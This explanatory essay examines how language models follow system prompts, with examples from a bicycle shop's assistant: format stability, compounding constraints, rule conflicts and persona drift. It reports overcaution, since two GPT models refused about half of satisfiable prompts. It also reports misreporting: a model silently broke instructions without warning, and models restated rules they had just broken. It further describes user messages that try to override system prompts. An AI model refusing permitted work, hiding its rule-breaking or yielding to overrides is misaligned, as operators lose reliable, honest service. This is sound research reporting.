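A model can also understand a task and still get the format wrong. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury gave eight small open models 4,000 short news articles to sort into four categories: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The prompt required a JSON object, with no text outside it, containing three fields: the category, a passage of 5 to 10 words copied from the article, and a list of three shorter copied phrases.

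Maiti and Chowdhury wrote four versions of the prompt with identical requirements and ran each three times. The table gives each model's lowest and highest rate across the four versions. The last column compares the original prompt with each of the three rewordings.

| Model | Output contained readable JSON | All three fields met the rules | Same category as under the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
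| Hermes 3 8B | 98.4–99.2% | 40.2–46.5% | 90.1–96.0% |
| Falcon3 7B | 95.1–98.1% | 34.8–46.8% | 95.1–95.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.0–97.5% | 40.8–43.5% | 90.8–92.8% |
| LFM2 8B | 96.1–98.0% | 9.0–26.0% | 92.9–93.7% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 84.7–98.1% | 12.0–34.6% | 91.0–95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.9–98.6% | 0.7–58.0% | 94.1–95.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8–96.0% | 8.8–51.0% | 82.7–93.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 14.1–88.6% | 0.8–15.9% | 20.4–35.4% |

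Qwen is the clearest case. The original prompt included the instruction "Return only a valid JSON object with exactly three keys", and 98.6% of Qwen's outputs contained readable JSON. Under the first rewording, which began its format rules with "Output only JSON, using exactly three fields", the rate fell to 31.2%. The category stayed the same for 94.1% of articles. For one article about golf, Qwen correctly answered "Sports" under both prompts, but under the rewording it left out the square brackets around its three phrases, so a program couldn't read the output. Chance doesn't explain the drop, because under the original prompt Qwen produced readable JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of the articles.

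The last column measures how consistently the models chose the same category, not how often they chose the right one. Rewording can break the format while hardly changing the choice of category, although for Olmo both were unstable. A plausible explanation is that choosing among four categories takes a single decision that the article makes easy, while the JSON takes dozens of tokens and one missing bracket makes it invalid.

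Even the steadier models usually broke the simplest rule, which was to return JSON and nothing else. No model followed it in more than 15.4% of its outputs under any wording. The figures in the middle column can be higher because they leave this rule out. Checking only the categories would have missed all of these failures.

Larger models probably do much better. Anthropic says its newer models can reliably match complex schemas (descriptions of the required fields and types) when told to, especially if the developer retries failures, though it is reporting on its own product. A developer who needs valid JSON every time can instead enforce the schema with constrained decoding.

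### What vendors advise, and how well the evidence supports it

Anthropic advises developers to say what they want instead of what they don't want. For example, it suggests asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" instead of writing "Do not use markdown in your response". A model told only to avoid bullets may write a numbered list or a stack of one-line paragraphs, because the instruction doesn't specify what to use instead. Mentioning something in order to forbid it might also make the model more likely to produce it.

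Rana's experiment offers some support for the second reason. The ban raised the probability of the forbidden word in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In most failures, the ban lowered the probability, but not by enough. Rana did not test a positive version of the instruction. Zhan and colleagues compared positive and negative wordings of word-count instructions, and some negative wordings did as well as the plain one. There is little published evidence that positive wording is generally better.

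Anthropic doesn't follow the advice strictly either. Its sample prompt for reducing formatting describes the prose it wants and then adds bans in capital letters. Branwen's prompt in *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts* also combines the two. It bans the stock pattern "It was not X, but Y" and then asks the model to describe what is present. When ChatGPT's limit of 1,500 characters made Branwen cut these lines, GPT-5 kept using such patterns. This was an informal trial, but combining the two adds only a sentence to the prompt. The shop's owner could write: "Answer in short paragraphs, as you would talk to a customer at the counter. Do not use bullet points or numbered lists."

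Anthropic also recommends explaining the purpose of an instruction. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them. The model can then generalize, perhaps by avoiding other symbols the engine can't pronounce. The shop might explain that its chat window shows asterisks and number signs as plain characters. The advice seems sensible, but Anthropic publishes no measurement of how much it helps.

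A third suggestion is to write the prompt in the style of the desired output, since removing Markdown from the prompt can reduce Markdown in the reply. This fits the way models work, because the text they continue includes both the prompt and their earlier replies. In *The Formatting Issues of Gemini 2.5*, a developer posting as RandomGuy complained that Gemini kept dropping a required title after the first few replies. Another forum user explained that the model follows the pattern of the conversation so far, and suggested repeating the rule every few turns.

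The evidence here also comes mostly from experience. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared Markdown prompts with other formats, but it measured how well models followed instructions, not how their replies looked. No format was consistently best across the five models tested, though one Qwen model reliably did better with plain text than with Markdown when the prompt contained many instructions.

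Instructions that suit one model can harm another's performance. Branwen describes a user who complained that Claude could not do even simple copyediting. The cause was an old system prompt, written for ChatGPT and pasted into Claude, which made Claude say almost nothing.

### Tone has no exact test

The owner also asked for calm, plain-spoken replies. Suppose a customer writes that the chain keeps slipping, and the assistant answers, "Your chain is worn. Replace it." Some readers will find this plain-spoken and others will find it rude, and both readings are reasonable.

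In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts rate 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The experts generally agreed more when they could point to something in the text. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 across 21 questions. It was 0.77 for whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings.

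LLM judges have trouble with much the same questions as human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, compared with 0.58 among the experts themselves, and it tended to be low on questions where the experts disagreed. The comparison somewhat favors Gemini, because Kumar and colleagues compared it with the experts' median rating, which smooths out individual quirks, but compared the experts with one another. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for genre, tone and style, and gives this smoothing as a likely reason.

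*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared how well five LLM judges agreed with people to how well people agreed with each other. On how well an answer did its task, the judges' agreement with people was 88% as high as agreement among people, but on two more subjective scales it was only 58% and 66% as high. Agreement also depends on the trait being rated. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between human and LLM ratings of individual replies was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, so an LLM may be unreliable for checking whether an assistant is too deferential.

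High agreement between reviewers can also be less impressive than it looks when they accept almost everything. *Handle with CARE* (2026) had three experts check tone labels that a model had assigned to online comments, and each pair agreed on whether to accept a label about 95% of the time. But the experts accepted 96.6% of the labels overall, and two people who accepted that share at random would agree 93% of the time. If nearly all of the shop's replies have the right tone, two reviewers can agree on almost all of them and still disagree about most of the bad ones.

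The verdict also depends on the reader. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked LLM judges to compare answers to coding problems from different users' points of view. On the same original prompts, GPT-5.1 beat gpt-oss-20b 91% of the time for an advanced programmer and 3% of the time for a beginner. These judgments covered more than tone, but a racing cyclist and a nervous parent could easily disagree as much about what counts as plain-spoken.

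The owner can reduce the disagreement by replacing adjectives with features a reader can identify. "Calm and plain-spoken" might become "no exclamation marks, at most one apology, and an explanation of any part name the customer hasn't used". A program can check the first rule and most readers would agree about the other two, although a reply could follow all three and still sound cold. However, *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the rules made LLM judges agree more with one another but no more with people, so the owner should personally rate a sample of replies and compare the results before relying on a judge.

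## What happens when one system prompt makes many demands?

The bicycle shop's prompt makes four demands on every reply. Prompts tend to grow as complaints lead to new rules. Suppose the owner adds six: quote no prices, explain any unfamiliar part name, use no exclamation marks, apologize at most once, use British spelling and give the shop's phone number. A reply now has to satisfy all ten constraints, so one that satisfies nine but contains a bulleted list still breaks the prompt.

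### Multiplying the rates

The chance of meeting two constraints is the chance of meeting one, times the chance of meeting the other given that the reply met the first. If failures are independent, the condition makes no difference and the two compliance rates simply multiply. The same holds for any number of constraints:

P(all n) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An assistant that meets each of ten constraints 98% of the time therefore meets all ten in 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of its replies.

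| Rate for each constraint | All of 4 | All of 10 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 98% | 92% | 82% | 67% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 12% |

To get 98% of replies entirely right with ten constraints, the owner would need about 99.8% on each.

Whether failures are independent matters little when compliance rates are high. With ten constraints that each fail 2% of the time, 80% of replies would be clean if no two failures fell in the same reply, and 98% would be clean if the failures always fell together. The product, 82%, is near the bottom of that range. Independence matters much more when rates are low. With ten constraints at 50% each, the share of clean replies could be anything from zero to 50%, and the product is 0.1%.

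The formula also needs rates measured with all the instructions present. A model that obeys a rule 98% of the time on its own may obey it less often alongside nine others. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested this with 216 writing tasks, adding one to ten compatible instructions that a program could check. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. With ten instructions, multiplying the rates measured for each instruction alone gave estimates that differed from the actual share of fully compliant answers by 34 percentage points on average. Multiplying the rates measured with all ten present reduced the error to 2 points.

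So the product rule worked well, provided the rates came from prompts of the same size. Some rates fell sharply as rules were added. In a companion test on writing code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 2% of the time when there were five others.

### Up to twelve constraints at once

The largest recent test of this kind comes from Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. Fifteen models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types, and programs made all 369,753 checks. The average rate for a single constraint fell smoothly as the number of constraints, k, grew:

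rate(k) = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each extra constraint reduced compliance with the others by about 8% of its previous level. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time.

The models differed a great deal:

| Model | Meets all constraints less than half the time at | Rate for each constraint, at eight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 constraints | 80.2% |
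| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 3 | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 12.1% |

Seven of the other eight dropped below half at two constraints, and Kimi K2.6 failed more than half the time with just one.

These numbers are probably less alarming for someone with a ten-rule prompt than they look, because many of the constraints are ones no shop would set, such as writing without a given letter, making the sentence lengths form a palindrome or spelling out a hidden word with the last word of each sentence. Vasileva calls the twelve-constraint prompts a stress test. The study also did not test the constraints as system prompts.

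The limit on output length also partly explains the low scores of models that reason at length. Most models had 4,096 tokens for reasoning and answer together, and some ran out. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth with that limit and second with 16,384 tokens. In a later run with a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score dropped below half at five constraints instead of three.

The owner of a system prompt will find it more useful to know which constraints' compliance drops most when they are combined with others. The table compares compliance rates for some of the more ordinary constraints, alone and averaged over all numbers of constraints tested.

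| Constraint | Alone | All loads |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Bulleted list with an exact number of items | 99% | 67% |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |

Compliance fell twice as fast for constraints on the structure of the text as for constraints on which words or letters appear. Vasileva attributes this to the difference between rules that take a single decision, such as whether to use a word, and rules that require the model to keep track of something throughout the text. To measure this difference, the study compares a partial-credit score with the strict pass rate. Compliance tended to fall faster for constraints that models often nearly met (correlation −0.58).

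There are many exceptions. Avoiding a letter was hard from the start (47%), but adding constraints barely made it harder. When models failed, they usually used the letter near the beginning of the response.

If this pattern holds, a model given a longer prompt should follow the shop's ban on exclamation marks more reliably than its 80-word limit, which depends on the whole reply.

Telling three models to plan before writing did not consistently change the number of constraints at which their performance fell below half. Retries and self-correction let models handle only one or two more constraints.

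### Why pooled averages don't multiply

Vasileva attributes the collapse to the product rule, under which modest losses on each constraint compound because failures are nearly independent. But raising the pooled average of 41% to the eighth power gives about 0.08%, while the observed figure is 5.7%, so something must be wrong with multiplying the pooled average.

The main problem is that an average can hide large differences between models. If one model meets each of eight constraints 90% of the time and another meets each 10% of the time, their pooled rate is 50%, which would imply that 0.4% of responses meet all eight. But the better model meets all eight 43% of the time and the worse one almost never, so the true average is about 21%.

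The published rates allow the same correction for the real models. Raising each model's eight-constraint rate to the eighth power and then averaging the results gives 1.5%, three quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5. Differences between models therefore explain a good part of the gap, but the prediction is still well below 5.7%.

Prompts also differ in difficulty. A prompt that asks for no digits and a particular word is much easier than one that asks for an exact character count. Easy prompts produce most of the clean responses, just as strong models do. When Vasileva sorted the prompts into thirds by difficulty, models passed 94% of the single-constraint prompts in the easiest third and 44% of those in the hardest.

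With six constraints, GPT-5.5 met each one 85.8% of the time. If its failures were independent, it would have met all six about 40% of the time (0.858⁶). It met all six at least half the time, since its rate of meeting every constraint fell below half only at seven. Differences between models can't explain this gap, because all the figures are for GPT-5.5. Its failures either were concentrated in certain prompts or tended to occur together in the same response.

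Some failures occurred together. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to attempt about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, and a refusal breaks most constraints at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer between the requested tags only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the program checked everything the model had written, often including its reasoning. As a result, most of Gemini's responses either met every constraint or broke many of them, and its average rate for meeting a single constraint (42.1%) was barely higher than its rate for meeting all of them (39.4%).

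For 601 pairs of constraints, Vasileva calculated how strongly failure on one was associated with failure on the other, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means they always fail together. The average was 0.067, which is consistent with the claim of near-independence: in a typical model, knowing that a response failed one constraint is little help in predicting whether it failed another. The highest values, around 0.5, came from pairs that depend on the same feature of the text, such as two rules that both fix the number of sentences.

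But each pair's figure is a median across models, so it hides the minority of models whose failures come all at once. A weak association also adds up across the 28 pairs in a set of eight. In a simple statistical model where each response has its own underlying success rate, and those rates vary enough to produce a correlation of 0.067, the chance of meeting all eight rises from 0.08% to about 0.5%.

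Vasileva also compares joint success directly with a prediction that assumes constraints are independent, and finds that joint success is higher for every number of constraints up to eleven. This is hard to interpret because the gap is largest, at 26 points, for prompts with one constraint, where independence is irrelevant. The prediction presumably uses each constraint's average success rate across prompts with different numbers of constraints, which is too low for prompts with few.

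Longer prompts are still unreliable, because each added constraint lowers the chance that a reply satisfies them all, and 5.7% is a terrible success rate. But an owner can't work out the success rate of a ten-constraint prompt by raising a benchmark average to the power of ten. It is better to run the full prompt on real customer messages and count the replies that satisfy every constraint.

### Evidence from system prompts

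Early tests of real system prompts found much the same problem. *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 system messages based on real use, each with five user messages. About 2.4 of the system message's constraints applied to a typical user message. GPT-4o, the best of the 16 models on individual constraints, met 87.1% of them but satisfied every relevant one in only 76.4% of its replies. The product rule gives 72% (87.1% raised to the power of 2.4), which is slightly too low. For Llama 3.1 8B it gives 38%, against an actual 46.9%.

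In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (February 2025), Mu, Lu and colleagues tested larger numbers of rules. They took the system prompt of a real text-adventure game and added between 1 and 20 if-then rules, each requiring particular text under a particular condition. They then sent messages that triggered the rules and contained no tricks or contradictions. GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and two other models handled a few rules reasonably well, but all their pass rates fell towards zero as the number of rules rose towards 20. Prompts from two public collections of custom chatbots averaged 5.1 checkable rules each. Most had fewer than 20, though some had that many.

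Models have improved a lot since then. *Prompt Design at Scale* tested five models in 2026 with 10 to 160 rules, placed either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Five rules covered things like the word range, the number of paragraphs and the closing sentence. The rest named words to include or avoid. These are the shares of essays that broke no rule:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
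|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Sonnet 5 followed ten rules perfectly in 94% of its essays, while GPT-5.5 didn't meet seven of Vasileva's constraints half the time. This is probably because leaving out a word is easier than meeting most of Vasileva's constraints. The number of rules is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless we also know what the rules require.

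The table also shows that the success rate on each rule falls as more rules are added. Sonnet 5 followed all ten rules 94% of the time, which implies about 99.4% success on each rule if failures are independent. At that rate, it would have followed every rule in 77% of its forty-rule essays. It did so in 24%, even though most of the added rules were easy.

Whether models followed rules better in the system prompt or in the user's message depended on the model. When 160 rules were moved from the system prompt to the user's message, the share that Claude Haiku followed rose by 6.6 percentage points, Gemini Flash's share fell by 8.7 points, and Sonnet 5's showed no clear difference. Mu and colleagues had also found that models good at following instructions in the user's message were not always good at following them in the system prompt. Results from one position are therefore only a rough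 guide to results from the other.

The order of the constraints may matter too, at least in long prompts. Vasileva shuffled the constraints in prompts with up to twelve and found that position had almost no effect. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Claude and Gemini models complied more with constraints that came later, while several other model families showed a different pattern. Compliance dropped noticeably for nearly all the models once a prompt had more than 15 constraints.

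Prompts for agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks, are harder still to follow. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a survey of this research, describes AgentIF, a benchmark built from the instructions of real agent applications. The best model tested fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. In AdvancedIF, a set of expert-written conversations that includes system-prompt requirements, GPT-5 with reasoning satisfied every criterion in 77.9% of cases. However, AdvancedIF relies on an LLM judge, which can overstate compliance. In a test by Harada and colleagues, GPT-4o passed 65.7% of answers to prompts with ten instructions, while a program that checked the same rules passed 21.3%.

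Following a system prompt's instructions can make the answers themselves worse, but it doesn't always. In Harada's study, code passed its functional tests about as often when the number of style rules rose to six. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* found that adding a constraint to the default system prompt lowered accuracy on questions about images from 83.1 to 52.4 for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 75.7 to 48.4 for GPT-5.4. Some of those constraints were demanding, such as listing the coordinates of objects before answering. Asking for a phone number at the end of a reply shouldn't reduce accuracy as much, but the owner should check that replies are correct as well as compliant.

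### When the rules conflict

The prompts so far have mostly contained rules that a reply could satisfy together, but owners sometimes write rules that conflict. An instruction to explain every unfamiliar part name makes it harder to stay within the 80-word limit, and if the list of parts is long enough, no reply can satisfy both rules.

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, measured such conflicts among 22 fairly ordinary instructions. For each of the 231 possible pairs, they compared how often a model satisfied both instructions with the product of its success rates on each alone. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible to satisfy together, such as at most 50 words and at least 150. Nine of these involved JSON, which rules out headings, bullets or a line of ordinary text at the end. Given eight instructions at once, GPT-5-mini returned valid JSON and thereby broke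 four of the others, and its output included no warning that it had done so.

About 12% of the remaining pairs also failed more often than the product predicts, although a reply could have satisfied both instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always wrote exactly five bullets or included a section of assumptions when given either instruction alone, but it never did both when given the two together. It probably wrote the assumptions as bullets too, which pushed the total past five. Instructions in other pairs helped each other. For example, models followed instructions to cite named sources more often when they also had to include certain sections, which gave them a place to put the citations.

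Vasileva found almost no interference between pairs of constraints, but this doesn't really contradict Anand and Chattaraj's result. Vasileva removed incompatible combinations in advance, which at twelve constraints meant rejecting about 98% of random draws. The correlations also cover only prompts that contained both constraints. If adding one rule always makes another harder to follow, compliance with the second rule falls, but compliance with the two rules isn't necessarily correlated. Anand and Chattaraj's method detects this drop because it compares compliance with each rule alone.

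They also combined up to 20 randomly chosen instructions without removing the contradictions. As the number of instructions rose from one to 20, the average share followed fell from about 96% to 60% for Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. Those figures overstate the models' weakness, because a random 20 of the 22 instructions contains, on average, about 12 of the 15 impossible pairs, so no reply could have followed them all.

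When two rules conflict, it is hard to predict which one a model will follow. Vasileva included 444 prompts that no text could satisfy. When a prompt banned a letter and required a word containing it, models included the required words 73% of the time and never followed the ban. When a prompt required numbers written in digits and also banned digits, models followed the ban 91% of the time and never met the requirement.

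The owner can state which instruction takes priority instead of leaving the choice to the model: "Answer in at most 80 words. If explaining a part name would take you over, skip the explanation." This adds another conditional rule for the model to follow, so deleting one of the two original instructions may be better.

### When the customer disagrees with the prompt

Under OpenAI's chain of command, the shop's ban on lists should hold even when a customer asks for one. In SysBench, most models obeyed the system message less often when the user's request contradicted it, but the drop was modest for the leading models. GPT-4o satisfied all the relevant constraints in 77.8% of replies to compatible requests and 71.4% of replies to conflicting ones. Qwen2-72B's rate fell from 67.4% to 52.6%.

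*Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* repeated the comparison in 2026 with questions about images:

| Model | Compliance, compatible request | Compliance, conflicting request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.4% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.9% | 8.4% |

The conflicting messages opened with an explicit attempt to override the system prompt, so they were closer to an attack than to an ordinary customer's request for a list. They made almost no difference to GPT-5.4, while Qwen3-VL-32B nearly always followed the user. The smaller Qwen models followed the system prompt slightly more often, at 17.3% and 19.1%. A model that is better at following instructions doesn't necessarily put the system prompt ahead of the user, and may be more likely to obey the latest request.

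Firmer wording improves compliance up to a point. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested the same system-prompt constraints at three levels of strictness, with users asking for the opposite. Average compliance was 78.3% when the prompt simply stated the rule, 93.2% when it explicitly rejected attempts to override it, and 85.0% with the strictest wording. Between the second and third levels, Qwen 3 235B rose from 70.6% to 82.0%, but DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. An owner who wants the ban on lists to hold when a customer asks for one should say so in the prompt, and then test whether stronger wording lowers compliance.

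## Does a persona set at the start last through a long conversation?

Persona drift is when a model moves away from its assigned persona as a conversation grows. A customer with a slipping chain may exchange twenty messages with the bicycle shop's assistant, while the owner's prompt stays at the top of a growing text. The assistant might start out calm and plain-spoken but be chirpy and long-winded by its fifteenth reply, and an owner who tests only opening messages would not notice the change.

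### How researchers measure drift

The simplest method is to ask the model about its persona. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, did this with pairs of models in conversation, one of which played a person looking for advice. Before the conversation and at set points during it, they asked that model three fixed questions: what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it. The questions went into a separate call that contained the persona and the conversation so far, so they left no trace in the conversation itself. Another model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The drift score is

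drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(answer at turn t), E(answer at the start))

where E is the embedding and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Two identical answers score 0, and the score rises as their meanings move apart. This is cheap and needs no judge, but it detects only change. If a model gets the persona wrong at the start and keeps it wrong, it scores a perfect 0.

Other researchers rate what a model writes when nobody asks about its persona. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues had models play people with symptoms of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder). Three LLM judges, who did not see the persona prompt, read stretches of the conversation and filled in a clinical questionnaire about the character. This method comes closer to measuring what a customer experiences, but judges can rate only the traits the model has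 a chance to show in the conversation.

When a persona includes exact rules, a program can check every reply. Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, generated conversations with 12 kinds of constraint, 9 of which a program could check, and stopped each conversation after three failed replies in a row. GPT-5, the best of ten models, lasted about 19 turns on average and met every current constraint in about 14 of them. These failures may not all be drift, because the simulated user kept changing the topic and the constraints, and a model could fail by losing track of which rules still applied.

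### Describing a persona and showing it

The method matters because a model can still describe its persona correctly after it stops showing it. In the study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, played a student with strong, moderate or mild symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had nine turns. After every third turn, the model filled in the questionnaire about itself in a separate branch of the conversation, and the judges rated the latest three turns. Both scores run from 0 to 36.

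When the model played a student with strong symptoms, the score from its own answers changed by 0.1 points between the first and last measurement, while the judges' ratings fell by 4.0 points. For moderate symptoms, the judges' ratings fell by 2.8 points. By the end, the model still described the student as restless and distracted when asked, but sounded less so in conversation.

A plausible explanation is that when a question is about the persona, the most likely answer restates the system prompt in other words. When the friend asks how the group project went, the persona has to affect the wording of an answer about something else, and many other things also shape that answer, including the story so far and the model's usual manner.

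Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the ratings could also have fallen because the conversation moved on to subjects that gave the student less occasion to mention lost homework or fidgeting. In a second version of the experiment, fixed questions kept returning to lectures, group work and homework. The judges' ratings for strong symptoms then fell by only 0.1 points, 97% less than in the first version. The models could evidently still play the persona late in the conversation when something prompted them to. But the fixed questions also asked about situations in which the symptoms show, so they may have raised the ratings directly as well as helping the models keep to the persona.

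Rules that apply to every reply avoid this problem, because every reply gives the model an occasion to follow them. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and tested them at five points between turns 3 and 12. At each point they split the conversation into two branches, sending the next request in one and asking the model to restate the rule in the other. The published rates imply 79 failures in 875 replies, and in 70 of those failures (88.6%) the model could restate the rule it had apparently broken. Some of the 79 replies may not have broken the rule, since a reply also failed if it followed the rule but handled the request badly.

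However, the models failed nearly as often near the start, so most of those failures were not drift. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for 47 of the 79 failures, and its success rate fell 10 points between those turns, while DeepSeek V4 Flash never failed. The shop would learn more from reading the assistant's later replies than from asking it mid-conversation what its instructions are, because it would probably give a reassuring answer whether or not it was still following them.

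How large drift looks also depends on the comparison. *Stable Personas* (2026), an earlier experiment with the same kind of simulated person, found that the assigned persona explained 80.3% of the variance in the judges' ratings, while changes between measurement points explained only 1.3%. A character with strong symptoms therefore stayed easy to tell from one with mild symptoms. But comparing such different personas makes any change within one of them look small, and the shop has only one persona to maintain.

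### The fading-attention explanation

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of drift. The researchers had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French" or an instruction to be constantly joyful. They then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and had the model answer it. A short program scored how well the answer followed the system prompt, for example by estimating how likely it was to be in French.

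Across 200 conversations of eight rounds each, the models followed their own prompts less as the conversation went on. They also began to follow their partner's prompt, which they could only infer from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted too. Both models are several generations old, so the result matters mainly for the mechanism that Li and colleagues proposed.

That mechanism involves attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. A model has many attention heads, each of which gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights in a head add up to 1. The share that goes to the system prompt at step t is

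π(t) = Σ α(t, i)

where α(t, i) is the weight on token i and the sum runs over the tokens of the system prompt. As the conversation grows, more tokens compete for the same total. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 50-token prompt would receive 10% of it in a text of 500 tokens and 1% in a text of 5,000.

In practice, models spread attention unevenly. In the head that Li and colleagues plotted, from the smaller Llama 2 7B, the prompt's share of attention stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. Even spreading would have produced a smooth decline. They offered a geometric explanation, which they proved for a simplified model. Inside a language model, tokens correspond to directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The text the model writes under a system prompt stays within roughly the same narrow range of directions as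 the prompt, while the conversation partner's messages add new directions. The prompt then makes up a smaller part of what the model draws on.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements show only that fading attention and drift occur together. The measurements come from one attention head, in a smaller model than the one whose drift was scored. Li and colleagues also found that forcing more attention onto the prompt reduced drift, which fits their explanation. But repeating the prompt also reduced drift, and strengthening an instruction might help regardless of what had weakened it.

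Zhu and Yuan's finding suggests that any loss of the prompt's influence depends on what the model is writing at the time as well as on the length of the text. If a model can restate a rule just after breaking it, it can still access the prompt, and a direct question is enough to make it recall the rule.

### Habit and imitation

A rival explanation is that the model returns to the manner it acquired in post-training. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. A judge model rated each reply for knowledge, style and staying in character, and all three ratings declined as the conversations went on. The characters' personality traits also moved away from their intended values and towards those of the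 same model with no persona. The conversations filled less than three quarters of each model's context window, so the start had not been cut off.

Reversion to the default could still result from fading attention, because a model that the prompt barely influences would presumably behave like a model without a prompt. It is more informative to compare conversations in which an interviewer asked the character about itself with ones in which users asked for things like a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. Both kinds lasted over 100 rounds, but ratings fell further when users wanted practical help, so length alone can't fully explain the decline. A request for a recipe leads the model to answer as a helpful assistant, while a question about the character's favourite book leads it to answer in character.

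Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, provide more direct evidence of such habits. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved towards a region of style and content typical of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when the copies had no side to defend. (They cite the Assistant Axis study, which traced a model's default persona to a direction in its internal activations.)

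Different models in the same debate also influenced each other. Claude Haiku changed little and drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. This suggests that imitation is another cause, because after several rounds the text a model is continuing contains many examples of its partner's writing. Imitation could also explain why Li's models picked up their partners' instructions.

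Luo and Laban found an extreme form, in which the model playing the advice-seeker began to give advice. In one conversation, a client overwhelmed by financial planning asks, in its second message, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Human readers found such lapses in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on which two models talked. Luo and Laban then relabelled the history given to each model so that it correctly marked which messages were the model's own and which were its partner's. Human readers found no lapses after this change, although the personas and the rest of the procedure stayed the same. This failure, at least, came mainly from confusion about who had written what. An ordinary chat service already labels the customer's and the assistant's messages correctly, so the bicycle shop is less likely to have this problem.

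A model can also imitate its own mistakes. In the conversations that Jia and colleagues generated, GPT-5 met every constraint in 73% of its replies, but in only 29% of those that followed a failed reply. The stopping rule exaggerates this gap because each conversation ended only after three failures in a row. The constraints that caused one failure also often still applied at the next turn. Even so, the figures fit the earlier point that one bulleted reply makes the next more likely.

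Drift can intensify a persona instead of weakening it. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) put simulated patients through nine exchanges of neutral conversation. In four of the five models tested, the patients' self-reported symptoms grew worse. If the models' attention to the persona had faded, or they had returned to their default behavior, the symptoms should have eased. The models may have imitated their own earlier answers and built on them, but this is a guess.

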